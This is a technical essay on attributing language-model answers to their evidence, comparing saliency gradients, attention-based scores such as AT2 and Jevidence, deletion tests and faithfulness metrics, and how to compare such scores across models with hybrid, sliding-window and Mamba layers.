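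Across six vision-language models, blocking the heads WISH picked lowered the log-probability by 0.21 to 0.88 on one set of images and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another. Blocking random heads changed it by at most 0.04. The best of the five alternatives, which compares the sizes of gradients for image and text, averaged 69% and 66% of WISH's effect on the two sets. The other four had at most 37%. One of these four picked the heads that gave the image the most attention and two others used the true outline of the object, so a head can attend to exactly the right part of the image and still have little influence on the word.

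WISH had an advantage in this test because it ranks heads by an estimate of what blocking them would do. But it estimates this in each head's own layer, one head at a time, while the test blocked all the chosen heads together and measured the final output. The estimate still held up, which is a point in favour of gradients.

The plain product of attention and gradient did less well. The study also includes a test that removes the most important parts of the image and measures how much less likely the words become. The average score across the six models and four sets of images was 0.99 for maps based on attention, 1.05 for attention times gradient, and 1.28 for WISH, where higher is better. Multiplying by the gradient therefore helped only slightly.

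Part of the improvement from WISH came from ignoring most of the heads. On one set of images, maps built from the selected heads scored 2.21, compared with 1.76 for all heads with a positive score and 1.05 for a random selection. Segment scores add up every head in a layer, so they may also hide a few heads that decide the answer among many others.

### Where gradients go wrong

When a model gives its answer a high probability, every gradient in the model shrinks. Contrasting two answers avoids this problem, but gradients can also vanish for another reason that contrasting doesn't fix.

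Suppose the library passage has two sentences that each name the electrical fault. Let e₁ and e₂ stand for how much the model takes from each, and suppose that B leads the next option by

lead = 4 × min(1, e₁ + e₂)

In the normal run, e₁ and e₂ are both 1. Lowering either slightly leaves the sum above 1, so the lead stays at 4 and both gradients are zero. Both sentences therefore get a saliency score of zero, even though removing them together would eliminate the lead. Leave-one-out also gives each sentence a score of zero.

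*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) proposes one remedy, called integrated gradients. The method scales the inputs from zero up to their normal values and averages the gradient along the way. Here, the gradient for each sentence is 4 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, which averages 2. Each sentence therefore gets a score of 2, and the two scores add up to the lead of 4. The method needs one backward pass for every point on the path, often dozens in total. The result also depends on what counts as zero, and for text there is no obvious choice.

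A gradient can also change sign as attention increases. Maka and colleagues recomputed the gradients for three heads while raising the attention to the chosen word from 1% to 99%. In single examples, the gradient often switched between positive and negative. A small increase in attention might help while a larger one does harm, and a single gradient describes only the effect of the small increase. Averaged over the whole dataset, however, the gradients changed steadily in one direction.

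This suggests that averages over many prompts are more trustworthy than the map for one prompt. But averaging has this benefit only if the scores keep their signs. If the gradient is +0.3 for half of the prompts and −0.3 for the other half purely by chance, the signed average is zero, while the average of the absolute values is 0.3. METER's scores drop the sign before averaging, so these errors add up instead of cancelling, and testing more prompts doesn't remove them.

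### Randomising the weights

A score that explains what a model has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights layer by layer from the top and drawing the saliency maps again. Plain gradients passed the test, but the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. They still showed the outline of the object because they mostly traced edges in the picture.

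A version of this test for segment scores would recompute them in a model with the same architecture but random weights. Some of the familiar patterns should remain, including part of the late-layer rise in the option-to-target share, because the zeros in the last layer don't depend on training. The difference between the trained and random models would measure what training contributed better than the trained model's scores alone.

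The check can only rule scores out, because a score could change completely when the weights are shuffled and still point to the wrong sentence. Shuffling the weights also changes the size of the gradients, so researchers would have to compare shares or rankings instead of raw values.

### Putting a number on faithfulness

Researchers usually compare methods by having each one rank the tokens of a prompt. They then either delete the highest-ranked tokens and measure how far the probability of the answer falls (comprehensiveness), or keep only those tokens and measure how much of the probability remains (sufficiency).

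Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.80, and a method marks the 34 most important of the prompt's 340 tokens. If deleting them lowers the probability to 0.35, the comprehensiveness is 0.45. If the model still gives B a probability of 0.70 when it sees only those 34 tokens, they contain almost all of the support for the answer. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, when the passage states the cause twice, marking only one of the sentences gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the model can still use the other sentence when the marked one is deleted.

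Both tests create strange prompts. Thirty-four scattered tokens don't make a text, and the model may react to the gaps instead of the missing content. Softer versions of the tests use the scores themselves as probabilities. A token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying in when the test keeps important tokens, and a 10% chance when it removes them. The test blanks a token by setting its embedding to zero, then measures the distance between the new and the original predictions:

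soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

where D₀ is the distance when every token is blank. (If the first result is negative, it counts as zero.)

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that these measures reward large scores. A method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 204 of the 340 tokens, while one with an average of 0.1 keeps 34. The first will probably preserve the answer better, even if its ranking is worse. It also removes more tokens in the removal test, so it changes the answer more. A method that gives every token a score of 1 keeps everything in one test and removes everything in the other, so it gets a perfect 1 for sufficiency and a 1 for comprehensiveness, even though its scores contain no information about the prompt.

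Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same number of tokens on average. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01. The rankings are identical, but the averages are 0.47 and 0.33, so the original test would treat the methods differently. Squaring the first set gives the second, which removes the difference. They repeat this for different numbers of retained tokens and plot the results as a curve.

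With Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best at sufficiency, but the researchers' own method, Grad-ELLM, did well at comprehensiveness. Its main ingredient is close to a signed saliency score. Grad-ELLM multiplies each value vector by the gradient at the attention output and by a token weight, then drops negative results. The weight comes from the match before the softmax, which spreads the importance over more tokens. The results provide some support for combining attention with gradients, though the same people designed the method and the measure.

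They also separate two questions that deletion normally mixes. In one version of the test, the model recomputes its attention after some tokens are removed, so attention can shift to other tokens. In the other, the model keeps the attention weights from the original prompt. The second version measures how much the content of the missing tokens contributed, given those weights, which is closer to what a saliency product estimates. The first is closer to the effect of editing the document.

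### Training a model to expect gaps

Most of these tests share the problem that models never learned what a missing token means. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the basic weakness of explanations added after training is that nothing in training made them valid. In their view, an importance score often measures sensitivity to small changes, which may differ from the effect of a change people care about.

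Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has seen a great deal of text with gaps and has learned to represent a position with no information. Its developers measure a token's importance by comparing the prompt with a version in which that token is masked. The model also divides each output word's score into contributions from named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, and a remainder that no named concept covers, which together add up exactly to the score. On standard benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average for similar open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

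The approach can't be applied afterwards to a model such as Qwen3-8B, which learned only from complete text. A model trained with the approach should not be confused by the gap a deletion leaves, but removing a sentence can still change what the rest of the passage suggests.

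## Can attention be trained to point to the evidence?

Steerling-8B required training a new model. Training only the score takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. Deletion tests measure a real effect but are slow, while attention weights take almost no extra compute once the model has run. Several groups have therefore trained simple formulas that use attention weights to predict the results of deletion tests.

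*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) scores each sentence in the prompt without any training. The score is the attention the sentence receives when the model is about to write its answer, averaged over the sentence's tokens, all heads and the deeper half of the layers. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, an evidence sentence outscored a non-evidence sentence 91% of the time with Llama 3.1. When the top-scoring sentences were marked and the question was asked again, Llama-3.1-8B's share of exactly correct answers rose from 58.9% to 68.5%.

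### One weight per head

Averaging attention across heads gives every head equal weight, although some are much more useful than others. *RCStat* (2025) compared the heads in one layer of a model. The best head attended to the tokens of the correct number, while the worst attended mostly to irrelevant tokens. The average included the correct number but also several unrelated tokens.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a piece of context s the score

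score(s) = Σ θ(h) × a(h, s), summed over all heads in all layers

Here a(h, s) is the attention that head h gives to all the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ(h) is the head's learned weight.

Suppose a model has only three heads. Head 1 tends to find causes, head 2 is not very selective, and head 3 attends to whatever comes last in the passage.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Plain average | Learned score |
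|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | | |
| Attention to the sentence about the electrical system | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the remark about budget cuts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The learned score of the first sentence is 2.0 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 − 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.60. The plain average ranks the remark about budget cuts first only because head 3 attends to it strongly, and the learned weights reverse that order.

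To learn the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, hiding every token of the context with a probability of one half. For each version, they measured the probability p of a sentence from the original answer and added up the scores of the tokens that were still visible. They then adjusted the weights to minimise

loss = −correlation(total score of the visible tokens, log(p / (1 − p)))

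The correlation is computed across the 32 versions of each example, and the loss averages it over the examples. All heads start with the same weight, so training starts from their plain average.

AT2 uses the same head weights for every prompt, while ContextCite, by the same lead author, has to fit new sentence weights each time. Learning AT2's weights takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need to explain 2,000 answers with 32 runs each. Each set works for only one model, but the AT2 page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, links to sets for several popular models.

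### AT2 against averages and deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four sets of summaries and questions. They measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of context. They also checked whether the scores could predict the effects of random deletions.

AT2 did consistently better than the plain average on both measures, and about as well as fitting a separate equation for each prompt to between 32 and 256 deletions. Its lead over the average was largest for Phi-3.5-mini, where the average did poorly. Weights learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as weights learned from the task itself. AT2 also beat a gradient method, but that method scored input tokens, so the result doesn't show how AT2 compares with the saliency scores of links.

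AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. But it had an advantage over plain attention in these tests, because it was trained on deletions and both evaluation measures use deletion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports that both measures tend to favour methods based on leave-one-out.

A more practical test was to use the scores to shorten prompts. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which are relevant. On 4,000 questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored whole passages, kept the highest-scoring ones and asked the model again. This improved the answers more than selecting passages by plain attention or by 32 random deletions per question. This may be because 32 random deletions give a noisy estimate for a single question, while AT2 learned from 64,000. AT2 had learned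 its weights for this test from HotpotQA's own training questions, so the gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention contributes to all the words a model might produce, not just the one it does produce. In the library prompt, the model might attend to the remark about budget cuts because it supports D, even though the model answers B. However good its weights are, AT2 can't separate support for B from support for D using attention alone, but a gradient that contrasts the two answers can.

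*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same approach to regions of an image. It takes its attention features only from cases the model answered correctly, so its scores may be less reliable for wrong answers.

### From predicting deletions to finding evidence

Cheng and colleagues adapted AT2 to find supporting text. Their method, Jevidence, is for "System One" models, which are language models turned into classifiers. They choose from a fixed list of options without writing any text. It also works on ordinary language models that answer with a letter, as in the library prompt. The training has four steps:

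1. Split each document into units, such as sentences and table rows.
2. Measure each unit's leave-one-out effect on the probability of the chosen option. These effects are the training targets.
3. For each head, add up the attention that the last prompt position gives to each unit. Do the same for the K positions before it, and average those K values. This gives two features per head.
4. Learn one weight per feature, so that the weighted sums correlate as closely as possible with the leave-one-out effects within each question.

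The resulting formula, called a linear probe, has 640 weights for Gemma-4-31B, two for each of 320 heads. Cheng and colleagues trained a probe for each model on 44,747 questions, without human labels for the evidence. The probe scores a new prompt using only the attention weights from the run that produces the answer, so no deletions are needed.

A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the scores only rank units within one prompt. A unit that scores 0.6 in one prompt doesn't necessarily matter twice as much as a unit that scores 0.3 in another.

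The test used 3,279 questions from seven datasets, including contracts, clinical trials and financial reports. Each question had fixed answer options and evidence marked by people. The median document had 36 units. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked unit was one of those marked. The two Jeff models are classifiers built from the models to their left.

| Method | Gemma-4-31B | Jeff-1.1-Large | Qwen3.6-27B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B |
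|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| SelfElicit | 11.0% | 10.6% | 15.6% | 27.4% |
| Summed attention from the last position | 16.6% | 15.6% | 16.2% | 23.5% |
| AT2 | 41.5% | 54.9% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 62.9% | 78.4% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| ContextCite, 128 deletions | 79.2% | 86.4% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| Jevidence | 88.9% | 90.3% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

Learned weights clearly help, since AT2 does much better than the summed attention while reading the same position. Jevidence adds 2% to 7% to the time a model takes to answer, while leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence. In a wider comparison, Jevidence had a higher first-hit rate than leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models. The four exceptions were all Qwen3 models, including the 4B and 8B sizes in which Li and colleagues traced information flow for METER.

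The choice of K can matter a lot. On the financial reports, Jevidence's first-hit rate for Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B was 69.3% with eight earlier positions and 93.5% with seven. ContextCite leads on this model only because of that dataset.

Jevidence beats the leave-one-out scores it learned from. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by what happened when they deleted the marked evidence. Where deleting a single marked unit lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, Jevidence led by only 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B. On the other questions it led by 20 to 42 points. These included questions where the evidence appeared more than once or where the model could answer without the document. Deleting one unit changes little there, but the useful heads still attend to the evidence. The probe can learn which heads those are from the questions where deletion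 does lower the answer's probability.

Negative weights make up 43% to 47% of the probes' total absolute weight. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that some heads point away from the evidence, but a negative weight could also clean up another head's signal. If head 1 in the example also attended slightly more to the end of the passage, subtracting head 3 would correct for that. A negative weight may therefore show little about what its own head does. The weight is also spread widely, with the top 10% of heads holding only 27% to 36% of it.

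### The positions just before the answer

Most of Jevidence's improvement over AT2 comes from where it reads the attention. Cheng and colleagues changed AT2 into Jevidence one step at a time and averaged the first-hit rate over eight models:

| Version | First-hit rate |
|---|---|
| AT2, reading from the last position | 46.8% |
| Only layers in which a token can attend to the whole prompt | 56.0% |
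| Deleting one unit at a time instead of a random half of the tokens | 63.1% |
| Reading from the positions before the last one instead | 83.5% |
| Reading from both, with separate weights (Jevidence) | 85.4% |

In the four Gemma-based models, the choice of positions to read attention from matters even without training. Summed attention from the last position alone ranked a marked unit first for 15.6% to 21.7% of questions. Including the three positions before it raised this to between 76.4% and 86.5%. In the four Qwen-based models, the same change lowered the rate, so in those models the earlier positions help only with learned weights.

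In these prompts, the last few positions hold mostly closing brackets and chat-format markers that follow the answer options. These tokens have little content of their own, but by then the model has processed the passage, the question and every option. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that classifiers could predict the chosen option just after the last option. The model may gather the evidence at these tokens, then pass it to the last position.

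A segment score with a single token as its target would miss the first part of that route. METER includes links from the evidence to these tokens in "the rest", and a separate score for links from the evidence to the target position would also omit them. Researchers could add a segment for the tokens between the last option and the target. Saliency would have an advantage over plain attention here, because its gradient reflects whether the last position later uses what those tokens collected. The effect may be smaller in a prompt like the library one, which has little more than the word "Answer" between the last option and the final colon.

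### The right evidence under a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers attend more to the evidence than to other text even when the model answers wrongly. Jevidence shows the same pattern. With Gemma-4-12B, Jevidence's top-ranked unit was marked as evidence for 89.9% of the questions the model got right and 85.1% of the 578 it got wrong. The gap was wider for Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, at 86.1% for right answers and 68.9% for wrong ones.

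Suppose the model answers D in the library prompt, and Jevidence ranks the sentence about the electrical system first. The model may have used the sentence but given it too little weight, or matched it to option B and then produced the wrong letter. It may also have attended to the sentence without using it. The ranking is the same in every case, so it doesn't explain why the model chose D. It measures whether the sentence is relevant to the question, which is what Cheng and colleagues wanted, even though they trained the probe on measures of influence.

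Another of their experiments, on 550 questions about financial reports, makes the difference clearer. They asked whether a proposed answer was correct, using the right number, a wrong number or just the letter "x" as the answer. Jevidence found the marked evidence about equally often in all three versions, while leave-one-out's first-hit rate fell, in some cases by 60% or more. AT2 and the other attention-based methods were also generally less sensitive to the change than the deletion methods.

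Cheng and colleagues count this as robustness, and it is if the aim is to find relevant text. But a model can reject "x" as the answer to a calculation without using the report. Deleting the evidence should then change very little, so a low leave-one-out score is correct if the aim is to measure influence. A method that still ranks the evidence first points to text the answer probably didn't depend on.

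The same caution applies when the answer is right, because Jevidence also finds marked evidence for questions that the model can answer without the document. A high score for the evidence alone can't show that the answer depended on it, and testing that requires an intervention on the same prompt.

Relevance is still useful for catching mistakes. If the model answers D and the top-ranked sentence says the electrical system was faulty, a reviewer can see the conflict without reading the whole passage. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the retrieved evidence this way, to check a model's decisions and correct them where necessary.

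## How can the scores be compared across models?

METER gives the same five scores for three models, which makes it tempting to read its results as a ranking. These are the scores for discovery questions that the models answered correctly:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to option | 0.1690 | 0.1682 | 0.1086 |
| Non-evidence to option | 0.0945 | 0.0856 | 0.0592 |
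| Question to option | 0.2508 | 0.2048 | 0.1471 |
| Option to target | 0.4685 | 0.5243 | 0.6614 |
| Rest | 0.0173 | 0.0171 | 0.0238 |

The scores are shares that sum to one, and Llama's option-to-target share is so large that it leaves less for everything else. Compared with Qwen3-4B, Llama's evidence score is 36% lower, its non-evidence score 37% lower and its question score 41% lower. So although Llama's evidence score is about a third lower than the other two models', Llama doesn't necessarily use the evidence a third less.

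Most of the difference disappears if we look only at the three scores for links into the option. The evidence makes up 33% of their total in Qwen3-4B, 37% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Llama.

### Ratios within each model

Dividing the evidence score by the non-evidence score works even better, because anything that scales both scores equally cancels out.

| Evidence ÷ non-evidence | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
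|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, right | 1.79 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Discovery, wrong | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Intervention, right | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Intervention, wrong | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Counterfactual, right | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| Counterfactual, wrong | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.14 |

On discovery questions, in all three models, a typical evidence token scores nearly twice as high as other passage tokens when the answer is right, and about the same as them when it is wrong. The pattern therefore isn't specific to one model or model family, although the wording of the options could produce it in all three.

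On the harder questions, the ratio is still clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones in both Qwen models, but in Llama it hardly differs between the two. Li and colleagues describe the results for the two additional models as highly consistent with those for Qwen3-4B, which is true of the discovery questions but not of this comparison.

The discovery ratios don't support a ranking of the models, because Llama has the highest ratio in one calculation and the lowest in another. METER also reports scores for right and wrong answers together, as the starting point for its test of repeated evidence. Those scores give ratios of 1.49 for Qwen3-4B, 1.61 for Qwen3-8B and 1.69 for Llama. Combining the separate scores for right and wrong answers, weighted by each model's accuracy, gives 1.61, 1.81 and 1.57.

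Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. There were 87 wrong discovery answers for Qwen3-4B, 73 for Qwen3-8B and 137 for Llama. The paper reports only average scores, and calculating confidence intervals requires the scores for each question.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that the logarithm of the ratio varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.7. The 95% interval for right discovery answers would then run from 1.67 to 1.91 for Qwen3-4B, from 1.83 to 2.09 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.70 to 1.97 for Llama. For Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, it would run from 0.89 to 1.23. Right and wrong answers would differ clearly, but the order of the models would be uncertain because their intervals for right answers overlap.

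### Why raw scores differ

Raw scores can differ between two models that use the evidence in the same way. One cause is confidence, which shrinks the gradients of the cross-entropy loss. With two possible answers, this alone can make scores ten times smaller for a model that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.98 than for one that gives it 0.80.

Some models also limit the size of their logits. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of model designs, lists a cap of 30 for Reflection's Beam, released in October 2026. Such caps usually have the form 30 × tanh(x/30). At a capped logit of 24, the slope is 0.36, so gradients passing through that logit shrink by almost two thirds.

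The scores also depend on the number of layers and heads. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads in all, while Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152. A sum over all heads therefore has 1.7 times as many terms in Qwen3-8B. Averaging over layers can instead lower the score in the model with more layers. If the evidence reaches the option in only three layers, with a score of 0.012 in each, the average is 0.0010 in a model with 36 layers and 0.0013 in one with 28.

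Models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Raschka's catalogue includes vocabularies from about 65,000 to more than 260,000 tokens, and a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens. Suppose the links from a sentence to one option token have a total score of 0.12 in each of two models. If one model splits the sentence into 30 tokens and the other into 36, the mean scores per link are 0.0040 and 0.0033. The ratio of evidence to non-evidence scores corrects for this only if the token counts of both segments increase by about the same factor from one model to the other. The count may increase more for evidence full of names and numbers than for the text around it.

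Attention sinks can distort a comparison based on attention weights alone. Dangal and Shakya found that average attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B was 3.7 times as high at 100 positions back as at five, while in GPT-2 it was 15% lower. Their samples at 100 positions back happened to include the start of the text, where the sink is, so they excluded that distance. They also found that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts.

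Newer designs make attention weights harder to compare even without a sink at the start of the text. Qwen3.8 and several other recent models multiply each head's attention output by a learned gate, which can shrink the output after the attention weights are applied. If the gate is at 0.1, an attention weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a weight of 0.05 without a gate. Saliency scores have an advantage here because the gradient includes the gate's effect. Recursive's Flint has learned attention sinks, which normally means an extra term in the softmax that belongs to no token. The weights on real tokens then add up to less than one.

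The prompt template determines which token is the target position. In METER it is a colon, but in a chat prompt it is usually a formatting marker. Information may also gather at different distances from the target in different models. Cheng and colleagues tested how many positions before the last one Jevidence should read, and three worked best on validation questions for Gemma-4-31B, while eleven worked best for Jeff-1.1-Large, a classifier built from the same model. Some of this difference may be noise, but a segment that includes the right formatting tokens in one model may miss them in another.

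Finally, accuracy affects any average that mixes right and wrong answers. Suppose two models each have a ratio of 1.8 when right and 1.0 when wrong. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their average ratios are 1.72 and 1.48.

Splitting the results by correctness fixes this, but each model still gets different questions right. Llama's 363 correct discovery answers may be to easier questions, on average, than Qwen3-8B's 427. The published counts imply that at least 203 of the 500 questions were answered correctly by all three models, and comparing the models only on those questions would be fairer. Endy and colleagues did this in their study of Mamba, using 672 facts that every model completed correctly. They then repeated the analysis with all the facts each model completed correctly and found similar patterns.

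### Models with different kinds of layers

METER's three models have full softmax attention in every layer, so at least their scores describe the same kind of link. That is no longer true of the leading open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of Open-Weight Models") ranked these eight among the most capable in November 2026, and Raschka's catalogue gives their layers:

| Model | Layers with attention over the whole prompt | Other layers |
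|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24, sparse | 69 linear attention |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38, compressed and sparse, combined with sliding windows | 2 sliding-window |
| Inkling 2 Small | 8 | 40 sliding-window |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10 | 60 sliding-window |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 9 | 63 linear attention |
| Mistral Large 4 | 72, sparse | None |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 48 linear attention |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 8 | 40 Mamba-2 |

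None of the eight has full softmax attention in every layer. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts 138 models from several years, of which 46 mix sliding-window or other local layers with global ones, 23 have linear attention or similar layers, and 9 have Mamba or other recurrent layers. Some models fall into more than one group. Researchers can still extend METER's measurements to a few recent models without these complications, such as Datology XL, from November 2026, which has 48 layers of ordinary attention.

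In a sliding-window layer, a token can attend only to a fixed number of tokens before it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 70 layers, and 60 of them use sliding windows of 128 tokens. Suppose the evidence takes up tokens 101 to 130 of an average METER passage. Option B begins at about token 267, more than 128 tokens after the evidence ends, so S(E→O) must be zero in those 60 layers. Averaging over all 70 layers therefore reduces the score to a seventh of its average in the 10 global layers.

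If the evidence were the last 30 tokens of the passage, all these links would fit, so the ratio of evidence to non-evidence depends partly on where the evidence is. A zero in these layers also doesn't mean they carry no evidence, because they can pass it forward in several shorter steps.

Sparse attention causes problems mainly in long documents. Mistral Large 4 selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each reading token. A METER prompt is shorter than that, so the model can select all of it. In a long contract, however, an unselected sentence gets an attention weight of exactly zero. Selection is all-or-nothing, so the gradient can't show the effect of selecting that sentence. Mistral Large 4 also reuses selections across layers, so one omission can affect several layers. DeepSeek's compressed attention raises another problem, because one weight can refer to a group of neighbouring tokens.

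Linear-attention and Mamba layers are recurrent, so they have no softmax attention matrix. Raschka argues that the ratio of recurrent to attention layers is more informative about a model than the label "hybrid". In Qwen3.8, a saliency score covers only the 16 attention layers. If the other 48 layers have already moved the evidence into the option tokens, the attention layers may not need to read it again, and the evidence score will be low even though the model relied on the evidence.

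Even in layers with attention, other operations may also move information between tokens. Inkling 2 Small, for example, adds short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it. Some models also reuse layers. GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106 layers. Each run produces its own attention weights, so a plot of scores against depth should count all 106.

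### Reading only the global layers

Cheng and colleagues dealt with mixed models by ignoring every layer where a token can't attend directly to the whole prompt. Jevidence uses 320 heads in 10 layers of Gemma-4-31B and 384 heads in 16 layers of Qwen3.6-27B.

AT2 did much better when it used only the global heads. In the four Gemma-based models, it then ranked a marked piece of evidence first for 42% to 64% of questions, compared with 28% to 43% when it used all heads. This may be because the training documents had only about 8 units each, compared with 37 in the test. Heads with a limited window may have covered the whole document in training but only its end in the test.

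Scoring only some of a model's layers is sensible for finding evidence, but it leaves out the routes that pass through the other layers. A comparison between models should state how many layers each score covers, because a score from 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers doesn't measure the same thing as a score from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B.

### Blocking a link without an attention matrix

Interventions can cover some of the layers that attention scores miss. Endy and colleagues showed how to do this for Mamba, which updates a running state at each token. In simplified form,

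state(i) = A(i) × state(i − 1) + B(i) × input(i)

output(i) = C(i) × state(i)

where the model computes A, B and C as it reads. Substituting each state into the next turns the output at token i into a sum over that token and all earlier ones. In that sum, the input from token j has the coefficient

M(i, j) = C(i) × A(i) × A(i − 1) × … × A(j + 1) × B(j)

These coefficients form a matrix M, much like an attention matrix. To block the link from token j to token i, Endy and colleagues set M(i, j) to zero. In the newer Mamba-2, the layer's computation can already be written as a matrix of links between tokens, so the intervention is more direct.

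A controls how quickly a token's influence decays. If B and C are 1 and A is 0.9 at every step, a token ten positions back has a coefficient of 0.35. If A is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.001. Each Mamba layer runs many such states in parallel, and Endy and colleagues found that the states that decay slowest carry most of the information from a sentence's subject to its last token. Blocking only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third had little or no effect.

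They could then compare Mamba with GPT-2 by plotting the relative change in the probability of the right answer against relative depth. In every model, the links from the subject to the last token mattered most in layers somewhat past the middle, as Geva and colleagues had found. But the Mamba models needed the words for the relation ("is owned by") in later layers than GPT-2 did. Blocking the first token had a strong effect in GPT-2 but not in Mamba, which is further evidence that large attention sinks come from the softmax.

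The interventions still don't match exactly. Mamba's coefficients don't have to sum to one, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. The closest equivalent in a softmax layer is to set the weight to zero after the softmax. Blocking the link before the softmax would strengthen the other links, which could explain some of the difference between the models. The Mamba knockout also leaves the gates and short convolutions untouched, so information can still pass between neighbouring tokens.

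Saliency scores could be extended in the same way, because computing them requires an output that is a sum of messages but does not require a softmax. A researcher could compute scores for Mamba layers by using M(i, j) in place of the attention weight. Linear-attention layers also update their state linearly, so the approach should work there too, though Endy and colleagues tested only Mamba.

### A procedure for comparing models

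A fair comparison would go roughly like this:

1. Give every model the same questions, with the same wording and order of options. Mark the segments by their position in the text, then let each model's tokeniser split them.
2. Compute gradients of the difference between two logits, such as the chosen option's and its strongest competitor's.
3. Use only layers of the same kind, and report how many that leaves out.
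4. Plot the results against relative depth. METER's knockout of layers 1 to 24 covered two thirds of Qwen3-4B, which corresponds to about the first 19 layers of Llama-3.2-3B.
5. Choose a control segment for each question, with as many tokens as the evidence and at a similar distance from the options. Divide the evidence score by the control score within each model.
6. Report right and wrong answers separately, then repeat the analysis on questions that all the models answered correctly.
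7. Calculate intervals by resampling whole questions, using the same sample for every model.
8. Block the evidence links over the same share of each model's depth, and compare the accuracy lost with the loss from blocking the control links.

The control segment is needed because inputs that cannot affect the answer may still score above zero. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency methods on small logic problems where they knew which inputs could affect the answer. Many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied widely. Schwenke and Atzmueller also question whether a score of 5 in one example means the same as a score of 5 in another. If that is uncertain within one model, comparing raw scores between models is even harder to justify.

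A ranking measure would avoid the problem of scale. For each question, a researcher could calculate how often an evidence sentence scores higher than another sentence in the passage. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the result. The measure ignores how large the differences between scores are, so it works best alongside the ratio.

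Each resample should use the same questions for every model, because the models all answered the same set. A question with unusually clear evidence will probably have a high ratio in every model. Separate intervals for two models can therefore overlap even when one model has a higher ratio on nearly every question, so the interval to report is the one for the difference in their ratios.

Accuracy lost in a knockout is easier to compare across models as a share of each model's accuracy above chance. Blocking the evidence links lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on discovery questions by 24.8 points. Guessing among five options gives 20%, and the drop was 40% of the model's accuracy above that level. The same drop would be 47% for Llama, which starts from 72.6%. Each model's accuracy without the passage would be a better baseline than 20%, since some models are better than others at guessing from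 the options.

The blocked window should cover the same share of each model's layers rather than the same number of layers, because small Mamba models behaved more like larger ones when Endy and colleagues blocked fewer layers at a time.

### Comparing open and closed models

Researchers can't run most of this procedure on closed models, because the models' internals are hidden. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear whether their findings about information flow apply to GPT and Gemini models.

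Removing text works for every model, and it is the simplest test for open models that combine standard attention layers with linear-attention layers. When Cheng and colleagues trained AT2 on Qwen models, they deleted tokens from the prompt because the linear-attention layers could still have used those tokens if attention to them had only been blocked.

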